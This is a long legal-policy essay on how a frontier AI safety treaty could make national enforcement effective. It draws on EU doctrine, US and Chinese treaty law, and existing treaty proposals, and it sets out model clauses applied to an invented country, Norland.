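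A country can also weaken the Chemical Weapons Convention through the statute that implements it. The American act of 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. The convention provides for analysis at outside laboratories and allows no reservations to its articles. Congress used ordinary legislation to make exceptions that the United States could not have made through a reservation.

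American judges later narrowed another part of the act. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had gotten her friend pregnant. In 2006 and 2007 she repeatedly put toxic chemicals on the friend's car, mailbox and front door. The friend suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the act, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

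The act's wording seemed to cover Bond. Like the convention, the act treated any toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone used it for a permitted purpose, such as farming or research. But the Supreme Court overturned her conviction in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Six justices said they would not read the act as covering local assaults, which American states normally prosecute, unless Congress said so more clearly. The other three thought the act plainly applied but was unconstitutional in her case.

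The ruling probably did not put the United States in breach, because Pennsylvania could have prosecuted Bond for assault and the convention lets each country legislate through its own constitutional processes. The main criticism is that the majority relied on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" and on the balance of power between Washington and the states, rather than on the convention's definition. The convention defines chemical weapons by purpose so that nobody can escape it by inventing a new poison or using a household one. The majority also did not say exactly which uses of chemicals the law covers, so a prosecutor with a more dangerous case now has to argue the point before American judges, who cannot refer the question to an international court.

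## Whether the EU doctrine carries over to a frontier AI treaty

Like the American judges in *Bond*, judges applying a treaty on frontier AI would probably have no international court to consult. The case for using equivalence and effectiveness in such a treaty anyway depends on four premises:

1. The EU doctrine constrained states because it had rules that courts could apply directly, litigants with a motive to sue, a compulsory court, national judges who accepted primacy, and sanctions on states.
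2. A frontier AI treaty could have each of these or a substitute.
3. National procedure is one of the main ways such a treaty would fail.
4. Remedies after the event are enough.

All four need qualifying, and the last is wrong about the most serious dangers.

### The conditions behind the doctrine

The five conditions did not matter equally. The doctrine worked for its first 15 years without state liability or fines. The Court decided *Rewe* in 1976, created state liability in 1991, and gained the power to fine member states only when the Maastricht Treaty took effect in 1993. Direct effect helped, but in *Slovak Brown Bear* the Court reached much the same result using a treaty clause that lacked it. But the doctrine could not have worked without the cooperation of national judges.

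The list also omits why companies were such useful litigants. Rewe and San Giorgio sued to get their money back, but refunds would also have served the purpose of the rules they relied on, which was to remove obstacles to trade. A frontier AI treaty would restrain companies, and those with the most to spend on lawyers would usually want weaker restraints. If an authority blocked a release, the developer could invoke the principle of effectiveness to demand more time or better evidence for its challenge. Copying the doctrine unchanged might therefore help developers more than the public.

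Some companies would have the opposite interest. A developer that has spent months on a mandatory test has good reason to sue a rival that skipped it, though both might prefer a lenient authority. Still, the Greek maize case, in which the Commission had to sue, is probably a better precedent for an AI treaty than *Rewe*.

### Rules precise enough for a judge

A treaty could be precise enough for a court to apply. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. A judge with a data centre's records could decide whether a developer had exceeded that limit.

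Governments would find it harder to agree on the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals whose thresholds for regulation ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a factor of 10,000. The threshold would also have to change as developers learned to do more with the same computing power. The MIRI draft lets the head of a new international agency change it immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the agency's council must approve the change for it to last more than 30 days. A national statute could keep up only by adopting whatever threshold the agency set, which would be legally difficult in the United States.

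### The United States

José Medellín lost his treaty claim under the kind of procedural rule that the EU doctrine addresses. The Texas courts held that his complaint about the lack of consular notice came too late because he had not made it at trial.

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court considered the UN Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with the decisions of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The ICJ had ruled in Medellín's favour. Six of the nine justices read the phrase as a promise of future action by the government and Congress, not as an instruction to judges. President George W. Bush had told state courts to carry out the ICJ's ruling, but the Supreme Court held that a president cannot turn such a promise into domestic law without Congress. A bill to give Medellín and the other Mexican prisoners a review did not pass in time.

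The three dissenters objected that the majority was looking for wording that treaties seldom contain. Countries put treaties into effect in different ways, so negotiators have little reason to specify that a clause binds one country's judges. The criticism is fair, but the majority's approach is the law and would probably apply to an AI treaty under which each party "agrees to ban" certain training runs.

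A frontier AI treaty would therefore normally need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate and then a statute passed by both houses. That statute could include prison sentences and a well-funded agency. But Congress could weaken it later, because a newer statute overrides an older treaty in American courts, the opposite of the rule in *Costa v ENEL*.

Revising the treaty's thresholds would cause another problem. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a decision that the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer made after the United States joined. The court doubted that the US Constitution allows an international body to make law for American courts. A computing threshold revised by an international agency would face the same objection unless an American agency adopted each change.

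Outsiders would also struggle to challenge weak enforcement. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to act against someone. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), it held that Congress cannot let people sue the government unless they have suffered, or are about to suffer, a concrete injury. Someone who fears an unreleased model would have trouble proving such an injury. Both rules also apply to domestic claims, so an equivalence clause would not affect them. A duty of effectiveness might lead Congress to relax the rule in *Heckler*, but Congress could not remove the injury requirement, because it comes from the Constitution.

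### China

China's constitution sets out who ratifies treaties but does not specify their rank in domestic law. Judges apply treaties directly in some commercial fields, such as shipping and civil aviation, where Chinese statutes require it. For World Trade Organization agreements, rules that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2002 require judges to apply Chinese legislation instead and, if it has more than one reasonable meaning, to choose the one that fits the treaty. They would probably treat an AI safety treaty similarly. Under a 2023 law on foreign relations, carrying out a treaty must also not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests, and the government could easily argue that inspections of its AI data centres would do so.

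Lawsuits would put little pressure on the Chinese government. People can sue its agencies, generally within six months, but not over state acts in defence or foreign affairs. The Communist Party leads the courts, and in 2017 the president of the Supreme People's Court told judges to resist the idea of judicial independence. Since 2017, state prosecutors have been able to sue agencies that neglect their duties in areas such as pollution and food safety. China could extend this power to AI safety, although a prosecutor would be unlikely to sue a ministry over a project the country's leaders wanted.

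Chinese enforcement could still be strong. Since 2023, many public generative AI services have needed a government security assessment, and regulators can stop a service without going to court. China also issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, two years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and changed its copyright law after losing a WTO case. If its leaders decided to comply with an AI treaty, developers would probably have to follow quickly.

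Other governments could not count on Chinese judges to enforce the treaty against China's leaders, so they would need their own ways of checking compliance. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats verification as a way to give each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments.

### What the proposed treaties require

Most of the proposals rely more on international supervision than on courts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that an international agency monitor each country's domestic rules. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) mainly addresses how a limit on AI development should end. *Treaty-Following AI* (Institute for Law & AI) proposes building a treaty's limits into the AI agents that governments use.

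| Proposal | Operative duty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | "Each Party shall create or empower a domestic agency" that penalises restricted research | A new international agency, with a 15-member council for disputes |
| Scholefield and colleagues | "complementary audits of models, information security and governance practices" | An international network of AI safety institutes |
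| Belfield | States without certified rules "would not be allowed to import advanced chips" | An international AI agency |
| Finke | "an upper limit on the amount of computational power" for training | Other signatories, mainly through the threat to a violator's reputation |
| *Treaty-Following AI* | Agents "refuse to take actions that violate the terms and obligations" of a treaty | The software applies the limit, and the state that deploys it answers for breaches |

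The MIRI draft comes closest to the EU's rules on national enforcement. It requires penalties to be proportionate and a "sufficient deterrent", much like the formula in the Greek maize case. But it does not require states to treat treaty offences as seriously as comparable domestic ones, or the domestic agency to be independent or well funded. The Council of Europe's convention, though weaker in most other ways, requires independence and resources. The MIRI draft relies more on international staff, who could interview researchers, work inside high-risk organisations and monitor data centres continuously.

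Belfield gives national regulation a larger role. Companies would first notify their government of large training runs, and later they might need approval both to train and to release a model. Because certification is required, a state would need an adequate regime before it could import the chips, whereas the EU usually sues a member state after it has failed to implement a rule. Governments would therefore have a strong reason to pass a law and keep enforcing it. The threat of losing chip imports would be weaker against the United States and China, the two most important countries, because American companies design most of the chips and China is building its own chip industry.

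Scholefield and colleagues propose audits that would allow the network of institutes to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. These institutes are mostly government bodies, though, so their independence would depend on the governments that fund them. Evaluations also cannot yet certify a system as safe, as the UK's institute has acknowledged.

Finke deliberately assumes a pessimistic case in which signatories have no way to stop one another's AI development. His proposal has no separate duty of national enforcement, and his survey of treaties suggests that reputation is a weak substitute. Parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change were supposed to submit new national plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by that September.

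*Treaty-Following AI* calls its mechanism "self-executing", but in a different sense from American treaty law. An agent would refuse a forbidden instruction whether or not any judge could apply the treaty, so enforcement would not depend on slow courts or reluctant regulators for the actions it covers. However, the proposal leaves out agents that private companies deploy, and other states would still need to know that a government was using the treaty-following version. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that designing current AI systems to respect agreements is probably feasible with a few years of research, but that it may be extremely difficult for more capable systems. The mechanism could therefore be less reliable for those more capable systems, which a treaty most needs to control.

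The council in the MIRI draft is the nearest equivalent to a compulsory court. Each member has one vote and most decisions need a simple majority, so no country could veto a finding against itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a council of the United States and China. This reflects the two countries' leading power over AI, but if they had equal votes, neither could outvote the other.

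Some of the proposed sanctions are much harsher than EU fines. Under the MIRI draft, the council could make a state give up AI hardware, call for economic sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept permanent second place and that the United States needs a credible threat, which he calls throttling, to encourage a mutual deal. Threats of this kind might deter a secret project, but they are too blunt to correct an understaffed authority, a three-month time limit or a country's rules on legal costs, and no government would launch a military strike over such defects.

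The duties in a UN treaty might at first be far less specific. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thinks it is too late to ask for a pause and wants institutions that can set safeguards and standards. Villalobos and Maas explain in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that a framework convention usually starts with loosely defined duties and leaves the details to later protocols. They warn that such a convention on AI could be ineffective unless it included strong obligations from the start on issues where states already agree. Until the protocols were adopted, there would be few specific duties for the principles of equivalence and effectiveness to protect.

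### Individual rights, secrecy and missing comparators

A duty to test frontier models protects everyone, so a judge might conclude that it gives no individual a claim, as in *JP* and *Paul*. A treaty could let associations sue, as the Aarhus Convention does, but a judge is unlikely to infer that right if the text does not mention it.

A safety treaty can also give rights to individuals. The MIRI draft forbids retaliation against people who report violations, makes contracts that would silence them "void and unenforceable", and requires states to offer them asylum. An engineer who lost her job for reporting a secret training run would have a personal claim and a strong motive to bring it. In many countries, she could also compare her treatment with that of other whistleblowers. The EU doctrine fits this kind of lawsuit better than it fits a general complaint that a model is too dangerous.

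Secrecy is harder to deal with. *ZZ* protects a person when the state uses secret evidence against them, but an outsider suing over AI would often need evidence that both the developer and the government want to hide. A judge could examine it in private, or an international inspector could certify a test result without publishing the details. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved, so one country could test another's model without seeing how it works. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government.

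Equivalence also needs a domestic claim for comparison. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no rules in South Africa aimed at general-purpose AI, and the government had withdrawn its draft AI policy in April 2026. But the domestic claim need not concern AI. South Africa licenses a nuclear power station, and a judge could ask whether people can challenge an AI safety decision as easily as a nuclear one. A government would reply that the two technologies are too different. After *Edis* that argument might succeed, and the minimum standard would then have to come from the principle of effectiveness.

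### Who breaks the treaty

If a company openly releases a model without the required test, the consequences depend largely on national law. Scher and Thiergart, however, expect governments to play a major role in AI development and assume that well-resourced states will try to evade the agreement. Better rules on standing or costs would not stop a secret training run in a military data centre, because the people who could sue would not know about it. Inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers are more likely to reveal it.

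Even where companies are the problem, court procedure may not be the main obstacle. Many parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention were years late in passing the laws it requires, and most EU members were late in naming their AI Act authorities. A short time limit for bringing claims matters little when a state has no statute to enforce or no agency to enforce it. Poor national implementation is probably one of the main ways a frontier AI treaty would fail, but court procedure of the kind at issue in the *Rewe* cases is only part of that problem.

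National enforcement could become more important as training becomes cheaper. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that if dangerous capabilities need less computing power, more people and organisations will be able to break an agreement. It uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for a policy's threshold beyond which it stops working.

The MIRI draft says intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with around 10,000 AI chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. It would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Used fairly efficiently, 16 of these chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second and would take two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations. If better methods made a dangerous model possible with a hundredth of that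 computing power, they would need only a week. Foreign inspectors could hardly search for every group of 16 chips, so the treaty would depend on domestic police, sales records and informants to find them.

### Acting before the harm

San Giorgio's loss was financial, so a refund could make up for it. No developer could compensate everyone harmed by an engineered pandemic.

EU law provides some remedies before harm occurs. Under *Factortame*, a judge can grant interim relief, and a breach of a safety rule can come well before any damage. If a developer skips a mandatory test, an authority or judge can still order the test before the model's release. But someone has to discover the breach in time, and the authority or judge has to decide within days or weeks.

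Several proposals therefore aim to stop dangerous development before a lawsuit would be possible. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research. If these signs appeared faster than safeguards could adapt, specified work would slow or stop. Wagman, who once chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that compliance is the better choice.

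The MIRI draft also sets deadlines far shorter than those of the EU courts. A state that faces a complaint from another party must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Once the council approves a challenge inspection, the state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

Requiring advance approval can still fail if the agency lacks resources. Under the same draft, states must report training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations to the international agency before the runs start, and a run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes. But if its members kept it short of staff, it might either let runs through unexamined or delay harmless ones for months, which would create pressure to relax the rules.

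### Leaving the treaty

A state can also avoid its obligations by withdrawing. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A government leaving to build a more powerful model would be unlikely to cooperate.

Finke recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal. He imagines a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up, and notes that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. The shorter period might persuade more governments to join, but it would give the remaining parties less time to respond if one left. His agreement would last only five years, with a possible two-year extension, so a lawsuit as slow as the challenge to Volkswagen's software could outlast the treaty.

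The EU doctrine did not stop Britain from leaving the EU, although Britain lost full access to the single market when it left. The threat of losing access to advanced chips could similarly discourage most countries from leaving an AI treaty. It would discourage the United States and China less, because each would keep its own developers, researchers and existing data centres.

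## Treaty clauses that protect national enforcement

A treaty on frontier AI could address weak national enforcement in its own text instead of leaving the problem to judges. Take an invented treaty with two main duties. Developers must have an independent evaluation before they release a frontier model, and they must report any serious incident involving a released model within 72 hours. A country called Norland, home to two frontier developers, ratifies the treaty and passes a statute with seven defects:

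1. The maximum fine is €2 million.
2. Anyone who wants to challenge a decision has 30 days to do so.
3. Only the developer may bring a challenge.
4. If a minister certifies that a case affects national security, the court must dismiss it.
5. The authority cannot suspend a release.
6. The authority has four staff.
7. The statute exempts models that a developer uses only internally.

Norland is much stricter about aircraft. Its aviation authority has 300 staff, can ground an aircraft the same day and can fine a manufacturer 4 percent of its turnover. People who live near airports have 90 days to challenge the authority's decisions. However, ministerial certificates also end aviation cases.

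### What the EU principles would catch

We assume, generously, that Norland's judges apply the EU principles to the treaty as the Court of Justice would and accept aviation law as the comparator. In this table, "effectiveness" includes the related right to effective judicial protection.

| Defect | Does equivalence catch it? | Does effectiveness catch it? | Treaty wording that would |
|---|---|---|---|
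| €2 million cap | Yes | Yes, but judges probably cannot raise the fine | A floor under the maximum fine |
| 30-day limit | Yes | Only if outsiders learn of the decision too late | A time limit that starts on publication |
| Standing for the developer alone | Possibly | Probably not | A right to sue for designated bodies |
| Conclusive certificate | No | Yes | A judge who sees all the evidence |
| No power to suspend | Probably | Partly | An express power to suspend |
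| Four staff | Hardly | Only after long inaction | Minimum resources and a review of results |
| Internal-use exemption | No | No | A definition of release that includes internal use |

Equivalence works here mainly because Norland's aviation law is strict. If Norland capped every safety fine at €2 million and gave every claimant a 30-day deadline, equivalence would not correct either defect. The government would also dispute the comparison with aviation on standing, because aircraft noise affects people who live near an airport and AI models have no comparable group of neighbours.

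The cap on fines fails the deterrence condition by a wide margin. If the authority catches one breach in three, a €2 million fine deters only breaches worth less than about €670,000 to the violator. A judge could declare the cap inadequate but, after the Italian VAT cases, probably could not impose a higher fine than the statute allowed at the time of the breach.

A 30-day limit would probably be defensible by itself, but it would be harder to defend if the authority told only the developer about its decision and everyone else learned of it in week six, after the deadline had passed.

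Some of the defects have to be fixed together. Under *Factortame*, a judge could halt a release while a case is pending, but only the developer can bring a case, and it will not ask a court to stop its own product. Letting others bring cases would help, but the minister could undo that by signing a certificate.

Having only four staff is hard to challenge because a new authority has no record to compare with the aviation authority's. The Court found France in breach over the farmers' attacks only after more than a decade of inaction. The failure to cover internal use is a fault in the treaty, since Norland can point out that its statute uses the treaty's own word, "release".

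### Scope and the two general principles

The wording and figures in the model clauses that follow are illustrations, though many of the ideas have precedents. The internal-use exemption needs a definition:

> "Release" means any use of a frontier model outside an isolated test environment, including use by the developer's own staff. The duty to report incidents also covers training and testing.

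A definition in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on frontier AI, refers to models "made available or used" in commerce. That phrase might cover internal use, although a developer could argue that its own research is not commerce.

"Serious incident" also needs a definition before the treaty takes effect, or nobody will know when the 72 hours begin. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposals for American law, cites a 2022 US statute on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, officials still had not settled how to define a reportable incident.

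The main drawback of the scope clause is that it threatens secrecy. Unreleased models are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and some may serve an army or an intelligence agency. Governments would probably demand a defence exemption before ratifying, which would put some of these models back outside the clause.

For equivalence, the treaty can settle the argument over comparators in advance:

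> Each party shall enforce this treaty at least as strictly as it enforces its law on the safety of civil aircraft. This applies to penalties, powers, time limits, standing and costs. If a party weakens its aviation law, it shall not weaken the enforcement of this treaty.

The OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997) specifies its comparator in this way for penalties, attempts, conspiracy and money laundering. The last sentence of the model clause goes further, so that a state cannot comply by lowering its standards for aircraft.

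Most countries have aviation law, and it seems a better choice than nuclear safety law. Nuclear safety law would more closely match the danger of a single catastrophic accident, but a government could cite the secrecy around nuclear plants as a reason to keep AI cases out of court.

This is probably the easiest clause to ratify, since each state has already accepted the standard for another industry. It doesn't require states to disclose anything new. States would lose a little sovereignty, because a parliament that raised aviation fines would have to raise AI fines too.

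A general ban on obstructive procedure would cover states whose domestic law is weak everywhere:

> No time limit, cost, rule of evidence or other procedure may make this treaty excessively difficult to enforce. The time limit for challenging a decision starts when the authority publishes it with the main reasons for it.

Article 41 of the WTO's agreement on intellectual property has a similar ban, which also covers "unwarranted delays" (text reproduced by the Japan Patent Office).

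Such a clause creates uncertainty for states, because they cannot know which of their rules it will override. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, suggests that the WTO agreement was unusually controversial partly because it was the first to require such far-reaching changes to members' legal systems, including minimum enforcement procedures. Publishing reasons also reduces secrecy, though an authority could leave out dangerous technical details.

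### Penalties, powers and suspension

MIRI's two draft treaties give no figure for the deterrent penalties they require. A figure would leave Norland less room:

> The maximum fine for a company shall be at least 5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or five times its gain from the breach, whichever is higher. The authority shall have the power to demand documents, enter premises and test any frontier model.

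A fine of five times the gain from a breach is enough to deter if the authority catches more than one breach in five. A minimum fine limits a parliament's control over punishment, and some states would object to letting an agency impose fines this large without a judge. The treaty could let courts impose them instead. Developers would want assurance that testing would not let a foreign competitor learn their methods from an inspector.

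The most valuable power is the power to stop a release:

> The authority may suspend the release or use of a frontier model for up to 30 days if it reasonably suspects a serious danger or breach. A court shall hear any appeal within seven days. If the authority misses the deadline for an evaluation, the developer shall wait for up to 30 more days.

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) bans running a plant without a licence and requires national law to allow for suspending or revoking one. AI regulators mostly lack comparable powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in its sample any power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions placed a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

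OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would make evaluation by a US government centre mandatory, but the centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan objects that this rule binds developers least when the evaluators are most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. The last sentence of the clause comes from this suggestion. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stronger system, modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

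Suspension burdens states and companies more than any other power in these clauses. A government could use it to hold back a foreign rival, and a mistaken order could delay a developer by a month in a fast-moving market. The quick appeal reduces both risks, but a country that sees its developers as a strategic asset may still refuse to ratify. The clause also has no effect once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone may have copied them.

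### Standing, whistleblowers and secret evidence

A treaty that protects the public in general should specify who can enforce it:

> Each party shall designate at least three bodies, independent of the government and of developers, that may challenge any decision or failure to act under this treaty. The treaty's secretariat may designate one of them.

The approach resembles Germany's vetting of environmental associations. The secretariat's choice is there because a government could otherwise pick three friendly bodies.

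Ratification would be difficult in countries that restrict access to courts. American judges require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, so the United States might have to offer an appeal to an administrative tribunal instead. China would be more likely to designate its state prosecutors, who are not independent of the government. The clause itself exposes few secrets, but each lawsuit creates a demand for documents.

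Outsiders cannot challenge a breach they never hear about, so whistleblowers need protection:

> Nobody shall punish a person who in good faith reports a suspected breach to the authority or to the treaty's secretariat. A contract that forbids such a report has no effect.

The clause follows the MIRI drafts, which also protect contractors, suppliers and relatives. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and its inspection system do not explicitly protect whistleblowers, who therefore depend on the law of the government they are reporting. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year.

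Protecting employees of private companies should be fairly easy to ratify, because many countries have similar laws. Protecting officials will be harder, because few governments will promise not to prosecute an engineer who tells a foreign organisation about a classified project. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* mentions rewards as a further incentive but warns that they may look like paying citizens to defect. If states insisted on a separate channel for classified reports, the reports would need to go to someone outside the ministry that runs the project.

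Norland's certificate calls for a rule based on *Johnston* and *ZZ*:

> No certificate shall end a case. A judge shall see all the evidence and decide whether disclosing it would endanger security. The person challenging the decision shall learn at least the essence of the reasons.

Intelligence services would resist this clause the most. They often share information on the condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission, and Scher and colleagues note that this can exclude even oversight bodies. A government might therefore have to break a promise to an ally or lose the case. The nuclear safety convention avoided this conflict by leaving each party's secrecy laws untouched, which made it easier for states to join. The same approach here would leave Norland's certificate in place.

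Developers keep secrets from the authority as well. Khan recommends that the regulator receive a full confidential copy of each published safety report and that someone rule on disputed redactions. A government would give up little by agreeing to this, because it would not have to reveal any information of its own.

### Resources and graded review

A duty to provide "adequate" staff is easy to evade, so the clause combines it with a number:

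> The authority shall have enough money and expertise to complete every evaluation on time, including at least ten technical evaluators for each developer it supervises. It shall be separate from any body that promotes the AI industry.

Norland would need 20 evaluators. The IAEA convention contains the general part of this duty, including the separation of regulation from promotion, but sets no staffing number. The US nuclear regulator provides a precedent for fixed staffing by placing two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) offers a way to judge the rest of the duty. It scores a regulator's independence and legal authority separately from its funding and expertise, so a well-funded office controlled by a minister would still score poorly on independence.

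A shortage of experts may be a bigger problem than money. According to Khan, a draft bill in Congress implied about $100 million a year for the American evaluation centre, but experts were scarcer than computing power and industry paid them more. Parliaments also dislike treaties that set their budgets. Small countries could meet the requirement by sharing evaluators, which would make ratification easier but would give foreign staff access to domestic companies' secrets.

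Even 20 evaluators may do very little, so somebody has to check the results:

> Every two years, experts from other parties shall grade each party on its laws and, separately, on its results, and shall publish both grades. Results include the time taken for evaluations, the number of inspections and the share of incident reports that arrive within 72 hours.

The separate grades follow the FATF's practice. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an AI organisation that could monitor countries' rules, as the FATF and the UN's aviation and shipping agencies do, and in some cases check whether governments enforce them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already grades countries in tiers. For AI agents, a country that has policies but has taken no regulatory action cannot reach either of the top two tiers.

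The nuclear convention shows how states can soften a review. Its parties meet at least every three years to discuss one another's reports, but the debates are confidential and the public summary needs consensus, so a criticised government can resist the wording. Published grades are more embarrassing, and a state may fear that inspection statistics will reveal where its authority is weak. But states keep control of their courts and laws, and many have already accepted this kind of review for their banks. A review clause should therefore be easier to ratify than the clauses on suspension or secret evidence.

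Negotiators are unlikely to get all of these clauses. Finke argues that an agreement that leaves its members too little sovereignty is more likely to fail through violations. He also observes that fear of nuclear war led governments to accept inspections they might otherwise have considered too intrusive. How many of the clauses governments accept would therefore depend largely on how dangerous they believe frontier AI to be. If negotiators had to drop something, it would be better to drop lawsuits by outside bodies than the power to suspend, because a lawsuit will often end after the release it concerns.

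### Detailed rules, general standards or a central agency

The model clauses mix different approaches, and a treaty could rely mainly on one of them.

Detailed harmonised procedure means writing the deadlines, fines and powers into the treaty, as the EU has begun to do for cross-border data protection cases. Anyone could then compare Norland's statute with the treaty and see that its €2 million fine is too low. Developers would also know the rules in every country. This approach could deal with six of the seven defects on paper.

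It would leave the staffing problem largely unsolved, because Norland could hire the required number of people and give them nothing to do. It would also miss obstacles the drafters did not foresee, such as a large court fee if the treaty mentioned only time limits. Detailed rules also go out of date. Scholefield and colleagues cite advice to revise computing thresholds as often as every couple of months, while changing a treaty can take years.

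A treaty with general standards and review would require equal treatment and effective enforcement, and let other governments judge the results. This approach suits countries with very different courts and covers obstacles that nobody foresaw. More states would probably ratify such a treaty. Reviewers could also criticise an authority with only four staff without waiting for a long record of inaction.

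But the internal-use exemption would remain, because reviewers can only assess what the treaty covers. Norland could defend the 30-day limit as reasonable and its certificates as normal practice. It could also keep any of the other defects until the next review, and perhaps longer, because a bad grade would not change its law. Developers could release several generations of models in the two years between reviews.

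A central agency would evaluate models and order suspensions itself. The strongest argument for this is that expert evaluators are too scarce for every country to hire its own, which is also the argument behind the EU's AI Office. Norland's low fines and lack of a suspension power would matter much less if an international body had its own enforcement powers. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agency to set standards and monitor implementation, and a mechanism to settle disputes. The proposal would allow very high-risk AI only in a joint international laboratory. That would remove the private developer's incentive to cheat, although someone would still have to supervise the laboratory.

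Moving enforcement to an international agency can reproduce the same defects. Member governments might fund only four inspectors, and the public might have no right to challenge the agency's decisions, as is already the case with the EU's AI Office. The agency would also need Norland's police to get through a locked door, and a minister could refuse to provide them on security grounds. An internal-use exemption would limit international inspectors as much as national ones.

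A central agency could also still depend on the consent of the countries it inspects. The council proposed by Scher and colleagues can approve an inspection of a suspected site only by consensus, so the United States and China, where enforcement matters most, could each block inspections of their own data centres. That veto may be necessary to get both to join.

Combining the three approaches seems better than relying on any one of them. The treaty could specify the scope, the minimum fine and the power to suspend, because these must be in place before a dangerous release. General standards could govern court procedure, where countries differ most, and a shared team of evaluators could serve states that cannot recruit their own. Norland would then have to change its statute before joining, and reviewers would have to check whether it had changed anything else.
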